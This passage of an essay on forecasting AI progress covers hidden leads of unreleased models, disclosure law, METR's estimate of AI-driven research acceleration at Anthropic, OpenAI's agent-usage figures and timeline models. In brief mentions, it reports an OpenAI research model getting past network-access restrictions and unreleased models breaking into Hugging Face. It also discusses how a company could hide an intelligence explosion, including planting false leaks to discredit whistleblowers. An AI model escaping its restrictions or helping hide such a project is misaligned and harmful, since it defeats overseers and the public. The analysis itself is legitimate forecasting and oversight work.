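| 1 January | 181 | 174 | 7 points |
| 1 July | 195 | 181 | 14 points |
| 1 January, a year later | 209 | 195 | 14 points |

In the first half of the year the public score rises by seven points, as it did before, while the hidden lead doubles. The acceleration begins in January, but outsiders can't see it in public scores until July.

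A change in the delay can mislead them in the opposite direction. If internal progress stays at 14 points a year but the company gradually lengthens its delay from three months to nine over a year, the public sees only six months of progress in that time. The public score rises by seven points, and AI seems to have slowed by half. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* makes a related point about rules requiring American companies to test models for longer before release. Such rules would not slow the growth of capabilities inside those companies, but they would give Chinese companies less to learn from, so the models that both countries release might improve more slowly.

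Converting months to points this way is rough, even when both figures are public. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, had been on average four months behind the best closed ones, or eight points on the index. At 14 points a year, four months would be less than five points. Epoch AI compares the eight-point gap to that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Scores rise in jumps, so a lead measured just after a jump can be far more points than the yearly average suggests.

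The estimated lag also depends on the tests used. *How far behind are open models* puts it at eight to ten months on private benchmarks, which model developers have less opportunity to train for, and finds that it looks much shorter on public ones. A laboratory's own figures are also hard to convert to public ones. According to hugobowne in *Epoch AI*, too few of the scores in Anthropic's version of the index overlap with Epoch's for a direct comparison. We therefore can't measure any hidden lead by subtracting Fable 5.2's public score of 174 from the score of Anthropic's November model.

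### Clues to the size of the lead

The simplest estimate uses past delays. Before the cases of 2026, the AI Futures Project guessed in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* that a new capability typically existed for three to nine months before a company announced it. At the two speeds in the first table, that delay amounts to 3.5 to 21 points. Past delays leave out models that companies never release, which might have the largest leads. Governments can also change the delay. In 2026 the US government restricted the release of Claude Fable and GPT-5.6, so a late release may be better evidence of politics than of how long a model has existed.

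**Announced results** set a minimum for what a laboratory's unreleased models can do. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis showed that Anthropic had a model capable of contributing to it. But a company chooses which results to announce, and may leave out its failures. Accidents can reveal abilities that a company didn't choose to show. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were also unreleased, according to Mills, and OpenAI probably didn't choose to demonstrate their hacking ability that way.

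Companies often give outside evaluators early access to a model, which proves that the model existed by that date. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a blog post by miclchen, lists these dates, mostly from research by Claude that the blogger spot-checked. OpenAI began recruiting testers for GPT-4 about seven months before its launch. METR got access to GPT-5 four weeks before release, and the UK's AI Security Institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. A company's own staff may have been using a model long before the testers were called in, so these dates don't show that companies now release models sooner after building them. Short access can also make the testers' findings less informative. Apollo Research, another evaluator, gave no formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because it would have needed much more time to develop the experiments.

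**Computing power** is easier to see than a model, since satellites can photograph a data centre, but it is a poor guide to ability. Epoch AI's database gives a rough estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ calculations for training Grok 4, a 2025 model from Musk's company xAI, which has an ECI score of 147. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model released about six months later, scores 148 with an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations, about 1% as many. Better methods and data can evidently make up for a large difference in computing power. An estimate of a company's best internal model based on spending could therefore be far too low if the company has found such methods, or too high if its new data centres mostly serve customers.

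Estimates of computing power can themselves be far off. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in December that people tend to overestimate how much computing power the company uses. By his account, most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, and many took far fewer (凤凰网 reports his post).

**Leaks** can reveal what a company would rather keep quiet. More than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills that unreleased models were "far more powerful" than the public ones. The number of sources makes the claim hard to dismiss, but "far more powerful" can't be converted into points, and the people most willing to talk to a reporter may also be the most alarmed. Mills also writes that the internal models had not yet surpassed human intellect in virtually every field.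 If that is right, neither company was hiding a superintelligence in November 2026.

Companies sometimes disclose events inside their laboratories only weeks later. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after an internal research model got past the restrictions on its network access. It disclosed the pause on 18 November, as unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026) reports. An outsider estimating OpenAI's internal progress in October would not have known about the 11-day pause.

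### When silence is evidence

In early 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov looked through foreign physics journals. In 1940 he had helped discover that uranium atoms can split spontaneously, and he wanted to see how other scientists had responded. He found almost nothing on nuclear fission, though physicists had published about a hundred papers on it in 1939. The leading American fission researchers seemed to have stopped publishing. Flerov inferred that their work had become secret because the United States was trying to build an atomic bomb. In April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project.

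He was right about the Americans. His inference was strong because physicists normally published such work quickly, so their silence needed an explanation. But the inference was not conclusive, since the war had moved many physicists to other work, such as radar.

How much Flerov could infer from the journals' silence depends on how likely they were to be silent without a secret bomb project. Suppose, using invented numbers, that he started with a 20% chance that there was a project, and thought the probability of silence was 90% if there was one and 15% if there was not. The silence is then six times as likely if there is a project, so by Bayes' theorem his probability rises from 20% to 60%.

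Suppose someone gives a 20% chance that an AI laboratory has made a major breakthrough, then finds that it has published nothing about its methods lately. Laboratories rarely publish their methods anyway, so the chance of silence might be 95% with a breakthrough and 90% without one. The silence therefore raises the probability of a breakthrough only from 20% to about 21%.

Silence is more informative when it departs from a laboratory's usual practice. If a laboratory has published a certain dangerous-capability score with every new model and suddenly stops, the gap needs an explanation, as it did in 1942. Even then, the reason might be legal advice or a faulty test.

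Outsiders can also look for reactions to something that nobody has published. In early December 2026, US security agencies and companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Apple issued statements about new advances in cryptography and urged a rapid move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. Mowshowitz concluded in *AI #197* that something important had happened, although the situation wasn't yet clear. Such a reaction is better evidence than routine silence, because so many organisations would be unlikely to coordinate it without a reason. But outsiders still have to guess what the discovery was and which model, if any, made it.

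### What the law requires companies to disclose

Most rules for advanced AI apply mainly when a company releases a model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines how three laws and one US bill would treat models that a company uses only internally.

| Law or bill | What it provides for internal models | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Quarterly summaries of risks from internal use, incident reports within 15 days, and protection for some whistleblowers | The summaries are confidential and leave out the test data, and nobody independently checks them |
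| New York's RAISE Act | Similar summaries, incident reports within 72 hours, and a register of developers | The register doesn't list internal models, and whistleblowers get no protection |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | General documents about safety policy | Research is exempt, and detailed assessments are due only when a company releases a model |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (proposed) | Regulators could demand code, training data and the models themselves | Enforcement applies only to models released outside the company |

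Both state laws cover models that a company uses "extensively" in-house, but neither defines the word. The EU act exempts research done before a product reaches the market, yet it counts a company's "own use" of a system as putting it into service, so it is unclear when an AI that writes code for its developer stops counting as research. Internal models also change continually, and in Europe the developer decides which changes are significant enough to require a new assessment.

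California's threshold may create a larger gap. The AI Futures Project notes that the law's pre-release duties apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. If McCandlish's figures include all the training that the law counts, most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall below that threshold.

Even full compliance would tell the public little about the hidden lead, because the risk summaries go to officials in confidence. Investors sometimes learn more. For example, when Anthropic filed to sell shares in October 2026, it disclosed that it had delayed pretraining a new model for more than a month to improve security. Tech Trenches argues that the delay was probably real, because lying to investors carries legal risk. But outsiders can't check how long the delay was, because they never saw the original schedule.

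Nuclear power stations have government inspectors on site, and drug companies submit their plans for clinical trials before the trials begin. AI companies have started to allow similar scrutiny voluntarily. Anthropic let METR's researchers in, and OpenAI has agreed to let at least some outside evaluators work inside the company, according to Mowshowitz. ITHome reports that Kaplan also recommends resident auditors.

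Such access doesn't necessarily make the evidence public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could remove any information that was not already public, and that METR could disclose any removals and whether its conclusions depended on the removed information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have resolved the disagreement.

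The AI Futures Project proposes a rule that would help forecasters more. A company whose models reached an agreed level on certain benchmarks would have to keep a public list of its best internal scores. Outsiders could then compare the internal and public scores directly, and the company would not have to reveal how it built the models. They would still have to trust the company to test its best model and try hard when doing so.

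### Could a company hide an intelligence explosion?

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, argues in Gultasli's interview *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power* that AI could start improving itself very quickly without the public knowing. Progress that depends on new chips or data centres takes months or years, and people can watch the construction. But if AIs improve themselves through better algorithms and training data, a company can use the computers it already has, so outsiders may see no change.

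A company might also stop selling its best models so that it can use the chips for research. If AI researchers are good enough, that research may be worth more than the lost sales. Davidson thinks this process could compress ten years of progress into one, though he sees perhaps a 50% chance that no bottleneck stops it. In *Three types of intelligence explosion* (2025), Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill contrast this with an explosion that also requires new chips and factories. That kind would presumably be much harder to hide, because it would involve many countries and industries.

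The essay *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* adds several motives for secrecy. A company might fear that competitors would race harder, that spies would steal the model, or that its government would shut the project down or take it over. The essay calls a secret intelligence explosion "somewhat unlikely, but plausible".

One objection is that too many employees would know. The essay replies that AIs could do most of the work, directed by a small team of people. A company can monitor everything these AIs write, erase their memories and prevent them from leaving, none of which it could do to human staff. It could also use AI to watch the remaining employees for signs of a leak. An employee who did speak out might not be believed, because "our AI is massively speeding up research" sounds like the hype people already hear. One reader suggested that a company could plant false leaks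 in advance to make a real one even less believable. Another thought a whistleblower would need proof, such as records of the AI doing the research.

Another objection is that the project would need enormous data centres and a great deal of money. Data centres are visible, but nobody outside can tell whether the computers are serving customers or running AI researchers. In principle, someone could calculate how much computing power the public models need and notice that far too much was left over, but that would require figures on usage and efficiency that companies don't publish. The company could bring in money by continuing to sell weaker models, which would also make it look normal.

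The AI Futures Project says secrecy would probably fail if the best AIs had to learn from millions of conversations with customers, because the company could not then keep them internal. Foreign spies might also discover the AIs, but the public wouldn't necessarily learn about them. Soviet agents reported on the Manhattan Project to Moscow while most of the US Congress did not know about it.

The events of 2026 give these objections some support. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, written in 2025, assumed that companies rarely had internal models much better than their public ones. By November 2026 companies did have such models, and more than two dozen people had told a reporter so. It seems unlikely that a company with thousands of human employees could completely hide an intelligence explosion for a year, but it may not need that long. OpenAI disclosed its September pause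 59 days after the pause began. If an explosion compressed ten years of ordinary progress into one, AI would gain about 23 points on the ECI in 59 days, more than public models gain in a year and a half.

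## Estimating how much AI speeds up research inside the laboratories

Suppose an AI milestone is ten years away at the old pace of research. If AI doubles the pace and it then holds steady, the wait falls to five years. If the pace is twice the old one in the first year, four times in the second and eight times in the third, the wait falls to two and a half years. A forecaster therefore needs to know how much AI speeds up research now, and whether that speed-up is growing. People in the field call the factor by which AI speeds up a kind of work "uplift".

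Outsiders can hardly observe how much AI speeds up a company's research. They can test a finished model, but they don't know how many people built it, how long the work took or how much of it AI did. Even the company can't compare its progress with that of an identical company doing the same research without AI. The evidence consists of staff opinions, records of what staff and their AI agents do, and the rate at which the company's models improve.

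### From faster coding to faster progress

"AI makes us ten times faster" could refer to writing code, to research labour as a whole or to the progress of the models, and the three can differ greatly. Suppose a laboratory's researchers spend 40% of their time writing code and 60% on other work, such as choosing experiments and interpreting the results. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast and helps with nothing else, work that used to take 100 hours now takes 4 hours of coding and 60 hours of other work, so the researchers are about 1.6 times as fast. Even if the coding took no time, the other 60 hours would limit them to about 1.7 times their original speed.

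Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Economists often use a simple formula, the Cobb–Douglas model, for work that needs two inputs. If labour and computing power matter equally and computing power stays the same, discoveries speed up only by the square root of the speed-up in labour. In the invented laboratory, labour speeds up by a factor of 1.56, so discoveries speed up by a factor of 1.25.

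Models also improve because companies train them with more computing power. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) combines computing power and better methods in a quantity called effective compute, the computing power the old methods would have needed to match the new model. A model trained with twice the computing power, using methods that need only half as much for the same result, has four times the effective compute. If computing power and better methods each supply half of the growth in effective compute, making methods improve 1.25 times as fast raises the overall pace to 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.25, or about 1.1 times its previous rate.

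| What AI speeds up in the invented laboratory | Factor |
|---|---|
| Writing code | 10 |
| Research labour as a whole | 1.6 |
| Discovery of better methods | 1.25 |
| Overall progress | 1.1 |

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from overall progress, asking how much faster research labour must be if AI has doubled the overall pace. Better methods would have to arrive roughly two to three times as fast, which would require labour to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Easy discoveries would also run out sooner, so after some months of fast progress the speedup needed in labour might be about tenfold. Cotra stresses that this would be as if researchers lived through ten days for each day that passes outside, which is much more than giving each of them ten assistants.

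A true doubling of overall progress would require labour to become nine times as fast, which AI that only wrote code could never achieve. For labour to speed up that much, the tasks that AI doesn't speed up at all must have taken less than a ninth of the researchers' time to begin with, so AI would already be helping with most of what they do.

All these figures depend on how much the bottlenecks limit research. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers added eight times as much code per day to the company's software as they had between 2021 and 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. Kwa (2026), of METR, nevertheless argues that the increase implies coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher achieves.

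Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and every project needs code and other work in a fixed proportion. Then, as Kwa points out, even instant coding could at most double their output of code. An eightfold increase would mean that researchers were substituting extra code for other work, perhaps by trying ten versions of an idea instead of thinking hard about which one to try. In a Cobb–Douglas model with coding and other work equally important, eight times as much code would give about 2.8 times as much research.

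The argument depends on each line of code being as good and as concise as it was before 2025, but AI can write wordy code. One reader of Kwa's note described testing more product ideas than before but finding good ones about as often. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion. At most, the code figures suggest that the strict bottleneck in the invented laboratory is too pessimistic.

### How fast people think they are

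A METR trial in 2025 gave a strong reason to distrust researchers' own estimates of how much AI helps them. IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?* (in Japanese) describes how METR recruited 16 experienced programmers who had contributed to large open-source projects for several years. Each listed real tasks from their own project, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

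The programmers in METR's study expected AI to save them 24% of their time. They took 19% longer with it, yet afterwards still believed it had saved them 20%. Nate Rush, one of the METR researchers, said the study couldn't explain the gap. One participant, Quentin Anthony, blamed the temptation to keep asking AI for a complete solution when the chance of getting one is perhaps 1%.

The slowdown finding is now out of date, since the models of late 2026 are much better. In February, METR (2026) reported a follow-up trial with software developers that pointed towards a speed-up, but the size of the effect was hard to measure because many developers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI. The gap between people's perceived and measured speed is a more lasting reason for caution, because a better model doesn't make its users better at guessing how long a task would have taken without it.

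The issue came up again when Anthropic reported a staff survey that seemed to show Claude Mythos making employees four times as productive. Under the assumptions used for the invented laboratory, labour four times as fast would make overall progress 1.5 times as fast, so the claim was serious. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a writer at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research said a gain of this size would radically shorten their forecasts, but wanted to know what question the employees had answered and how long they had spent on it. The writer added that Anthropic should say so if it didn't consider the survey very meaningful. Redwood also wanted senior people such as Jared Kaplan to give their own estimate of a precisely defined quantity.

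Redwood suggested a precise quantity, serial labour acceleration, which is roughly how much faster people would have to work without AI to achieve the same result. *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay from just before the Mythos announcement, put the speed-up at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6, up from 1.4 at the start of the year. That estimate covered only research engineering. Compared with it, a fourfold gain from one new model would have been a very large jump.

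METR (2026) made a similar complaint in May about another staff survey, in Anthropic's February risk report. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of its small sample, the coarseness and framing of its questions, and the known difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions.

### What OpenAI counted

OpenAI has published records of what its researchers and their agents do. Its *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) announced that OpenAI had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". The company uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

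Until June 2026, OpenAI's agents ran for fewer hours in total than its research staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day on agents, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth of users each used more than $7,000. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including project managers.

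Each person running experiments at OpenAI ran more of them in August than in any month since the company began counting in January 2025. The increase coincided with wider use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. But the company's computing power also grew a lot over the same period, which would allow more experiments even without an agent.

The agents also took on more varied work. In January they mostly wrote code, and by August they were doing much more technical troubleshooting and monitoring of training runs. Attendance fell at some teams' help sessions for researchers, and one team stopped holding them. High-level planning still made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote.

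OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and found that success rates generally rose between January and July. Even so, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. For a forecaster the figures have very different uses:

| OpenAI's figure | What it measures |
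|---|---|
| 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday | Activity, namely how long agents run |
| $600 and $7,000 a day | Activity, namely how much computing agents use |
| Experiments per person | Activity, which computing power also affects |
| Success rate on researchers' tasks | What agents can do |
| Human interventions | How far agents still need people |

None of these numbers measures progress. OpenAI itself expects the overall pace of research to rise more slowly than they do, because people will spend more and more of their time on the tasks that are hardest to automate.

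An agent that spends eight hours on a mistake adds a full workday to the total. If an agent-workday were worth as much as a human one, OpenAI's research labour would have quadrupled, and by the earlier calculation its research would be moving about 1.5 times as fast as before. Yet in November OpenAI found only a small increase in how fast its models were improving. Either an agent-workday is worth much less than a human one, or other bottlenecks slow research more than assumed in that calculation, or the gains have not yet reached finished models.

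Computing power seems to be a bottleneck. In August OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the share of its chips used for experiments on models of that class fell by 59% in a week. Experiments on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. Researchers evidently had other work waiting for the chips, as we would expect if ideas and code were already plentiful.

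### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR tried to measure progress itself. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Claude for free.

Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as saying it had access to Anthropic's data on test scores for unreleased models, the computing power used in training, the efficiency of its methods over time, headcount, code output and spending on agents. Anthropic held back a few items it considered too sensitive, and the interviews avoided some topics. METR then gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages to redact before publication.

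The main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

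The estimate depends a good deal on which models it includes. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given 1.7, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that there are three of these, which finished training between July and October. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, it got 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

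A ratio also depends on the earlier rate it is measured against. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes METR's warning that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If scores now rise by 28 points a year, for example, that is twice an old rate of 14 but only 1.4 times an old rate of 20. The AECI, like Epoch's index, favours tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the improvement. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd suggests it may lean heavily towards programming by agents, which is what Anthropic's models do best.

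Anthropic had already reached a similar estimate. Its public risk report of August said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was just under two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it also considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private figures.

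The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets an early-warning threshold at a doubling of progress that AI could plausibly have caused. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models might well have crossed the threshold already.

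### How much of the doubling is due to AI

METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration as of October 2026, perhaps about 80%, but called this very uncertain. One way to apply the 80% is to credit AI with four-fifths of a doubling, which, when factors multiply, is 2 to the power 0.8, or about 1.7. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) also arrive at 1.7 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They moved their forecasts much earlier, mainly because of METR's report.

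METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, had not caused the acceleration. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR also considered a hiring spree, a large amount of new data and a research breakthrough. Any of these could have started the acceleration, but METR didn't think they could explain why it had lasted so long. METR believes that in late 2025, causes other than AI played a large part.

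Staff gave a far higher figure in informal Slack polls. Users of Anthropic's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had said of Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because people had put little effort into their answers. Cotra points out that 12 is surprisingly close to the uplift of about ten that a doubling of progress would need. But the calculation behind the ten assumes that AI caused the doubling, so the match can't show that it did.

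The polls also suggest that AI isn't doing the research by itself. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly assists people, though METR saw signs that agents working alone would soon contribute more. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post in which Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI working alone can't yet make the most important contributions to training models.

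Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure from the public version of METR's assessment. McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check but defended the decision. The public version describes the kinds of evidence Anthropic removed, but readers have to trust METR's judgement about what that evidence means.

Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. This is a reason to give that judgement some weight, since the team was not confirming what it already believed. However, while METR's researchers saw no sign of a major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, their picture of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment and might well have changed again with a few more weeks.

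### Other explanations for the same curve

Without the removed evidence, outsiders are left with a curve that became steeper. Philosophers say that evidence underdetermines a theory when rival theories explain it equally well. Suppose a company's score used to rise by 14 points a year and now rises by 28. In this invented example, any of three causes could be responsible:

| Points a year from | Before | If the cause is computing power | If the cause is better human research | If the cause is automation |
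|---|---|---|---|---|
| More computing power | 7 | 21 | 7 | 7 |
| Research by people | 7 | 7 | 21 | 7 |
| Extra research thanks to AI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Total | 14 | 28 | 28 | 28 |

The causes produce identical totals, so measuring the score more carefully cannot tell them apart. But the cause matters for estimating when superintelligence might arrive. Computing power can only grow as fast as companies can buy chips and electricity, and the effect of a breakthrough may fade, while automation could speed up further automation.

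METR's evidence counts most strongly against computing power as the explanation for faster progress, because METR saw Anthropic's figures for the computing power used in training. But companies also use computing power for experiments, and an increase there would produce better methods, which might be mistaken for the result of better research. OpenAI's record number of experiments could likewise reflect either more computing power or better research.

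Better human research is harder to rule out as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration. Epoch AI fitted several curves to the history of AI progress and checked how well each predicted data left out of the fit. It found an acceleration and attributed it to reasoning models, which are trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. People developed that method, and it kept producing gains long after they discovered it. A similar discovery at Anthropic could have kept progress fast for a year, so the length of the acceleration is weaker evidence for automation than it first appears.

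Progress over the next year or two should help show what is causing the acceleration. If the cause is computing power, progress should follow the growth in chips. If it is a single discovery, progress should eventually slow to roughly its old rate. If it is automation, progress may keep speeding up as each model helps more than the last. A steady pace would be harder to interpret. Cotra explains that as ideas get harder to find, AI's contribution has to keep growing just to hold the new pace, so automation could be increasing quickly while the pace of progress looks constant.

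Comparing companies could help sooner. OpenAI's researchers also use agents heavily, yet progress in its models sped up only slightly. This is some evidence against the view that automation alone doubled Anthropic's pace. It isn't decisive, because the security restrictions of July and August sharply reduced OpenAI's reinforcement learning for a time, and Anthropic's agents may be more useful. If several laboratories published the same measures of automation and progress, outsiders could see whether the most automated ones were speeding up the most.

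An experiment inside a laboratory would separate the causes best. The company could take 20 similar research projects, give every team the same computing power, and let ten teams, chosen at random, use its newest model. The others would work for two months with a model too old to help much. The company would then measure how much each team had reduced the computing power needed to train a model of a given quality. If AI makes research labour ten times as fast, the teams with the newest model should progress about three times as fast (the square root of ten), and a difference that large might be visible even in a small trial.

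The company would lose some research time, and some staff might refuse to work with an old model, as METR's programmers did. It would also have to stop the teams from sharing discoveries. But it could publish the ratio between the two groups' results without describing any of its methods, so competitors would learn how much AI helps but not how to copy it.

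## Projecting from the evidence to a date

To turn a rate of progress into a date, a forecaster has to estimate how much progress the milestone still requires and how the rate will change. For decades forecasters based the first estimate on the human brain. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec compared computers with the brain's speed of calculation and predicted human-level AI by 2010, a date he later moved to 2040. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing power it would take to train something like a brain, and got a median date of about 2050. Tom Davidson added recursive self-improvement to the calculation in 2023, which brought the median forward to 2043, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. Computing power and methods have since improved faster than Davidson assumed, and with newer data his model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

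Forecasters can now extrapolate from what AI systems already do, so they no longer need the brain as a yardstick. The most detailed attempt to do this is the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), whose main authors include Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project.

### How the model works

The model tracks effective compute, which counts better methods as if they were extra chips. Each simulation repeats the same loop:

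1. The forecaster supplies projections of the leading company's computing power and staff.
2. Staff, AI and experiments together produce better methods, which get harder to find as the easy ones run out.
3. Better methods and more chips raise effective compute.
4. Higher effective compute lets AI do more of the coding, which speeds up the search for methods in step 2.
5. When effective compute reaches a level that the forecaster has set in advance, the Automated Coder has arrived.

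After that, faster coding helps less and less, because the company doesn't have enough chips to run all the experiments its AI could write. Progress then depends on research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. The Superhuman AI Researcher arrives when AI can do all the coding and its taste matches that of the best human researcher. From there AI improves itself, and the model continues to superintelligence, defined as exceeding the best humans by twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional. This definition puts a number on "greatly exceeds", though the paper calls its conversion from research ability to general ability very rough.

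The speed of the last stage depends on whether taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. Suppose only taste is improving, and the first doubling of research speed takes 12 months. With Lifland's median settings of December 2025, each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before, so five doublings take about seven and a half years. In the project's previous model, each took about 30% less time than the last, so five would take under three years. Lifland's settings were uncertain, and in 38% of simulations each doubling was faster than the last. A growing supply of chips would shorten the wait in either case.

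The computer runs thousands of these simulations, drawing the settings from ranges the forecaster finds plausible. The forecast is the resulting spread of arrival dates. The authors say that only some of the settings are based on data and that the others are intuitive guesses.

### Where to put the finishing line

The first version of the model used METR's time horizon to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires. The forecaster extends the trend in horizons, guesses how long a horizon an Automated Coder would need, and works out how much effective compute would produce that horizon.

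The researchers who took this approach say it has huge weaknesses. Nobody knows which horizon is long enough, or whether any finite one is. In a January note, METR (2026) asked whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace a person on a three-year project under a manager's usual guidance, or could do the whole job alone. We can't tell from METR's tasks, because none of them involves going back and forth with a human.

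The shape of the trend causes even more trouble. An AI that outperformed people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, so the authors expect doublings to get easier at some point. Take an invented case in which the horizon is now 16 hours and the next doubling takes four months:

| Each later doubling takes | Months to one working year | Months to 100 working years | Months to an infinite horizon |
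|---|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 21 | 30 | 40 |
| The same time | 28 | 54 | Never |
| 10% more time than the last | 38 | 106 | Never |

The forecaster's choice of horizon can move the date by more than five years if doublings get slower, but it hardly matters if they get quicker. The AI Futures Model's setting for whether doublings speed up or slow down can shift the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049, according to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa. More data on long tasks would help, but METR is running out of tasks that can supply it. Kokotajlo worried in December 2025 that METR would have more or less given up measuring horizons by 2027.

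*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explains two other ways to set the requirement, which the AI Futures Project added in August 2026. One uses revenue. The leading model developer's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), so a forecaster can guess how much a company with an Automated Coder would earn and convert that into a score. If the guess is ten times today's revenue, and the index keeps rising by 14 points a year, the Automated Coder is about 13 months away. If the guess is 100 times, it is about 26 months away. An advantage of using revenue is that accountants measure it, but the project notes that it also depends on profit margins and on how many chips a company reserves for customers. The revenue an Automated Coder should bring in is also hard to estimate.

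The authors' favourite anchor is uplift in coding.

### The uplift calculation

An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the method tracks uplift minus 1, the extra speed that AI provides, and assumes that it doubles at regular intervals. If uplift is now *u*, the Automated Coder requires *U*, and the doubling time is *d*, then

wait = d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

In August, Kokotajlo's median estimates were that uplift was 2, that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and that the Automated Coder required an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 therefore had to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. That put the Automated Coder in May 2028.

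The answer changes a great deal with other inputs, all of them invented here:

| Uplift now | Doubling time | Months to an uplift of 10 | Months to an uplift of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 months | 13 | 22 |
| 2 | 8 months | 25 | 45 |
| 1.2 | 4 months | 22 | 32 |
| 1.2 | 8 months | 44 | 63 |

The doubling time makes the biggest difference, since changing it from four months to eight doubles every projected wait. Requiring an uplift of 50 instead of 10 adds only about 2.4 doublings.

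Public data don't settle the doubling time. In Anthropic's staff surveys, reported uplift rose from 1.25 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4 with Claude Mythos Preview about seven months later. Uplift minus 1 therefore rose from 0.25 to 3, which is 3.6 doublings, or about one every two months. But the 1.25 was the median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding agent, while the 4 was a geometric mean from another survey. Mythos was also ahead of Anthropic's usual trend, and correcting for that lengthens the doubling time to about three and a half months. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly because colleagues he respects thought growth was slower.

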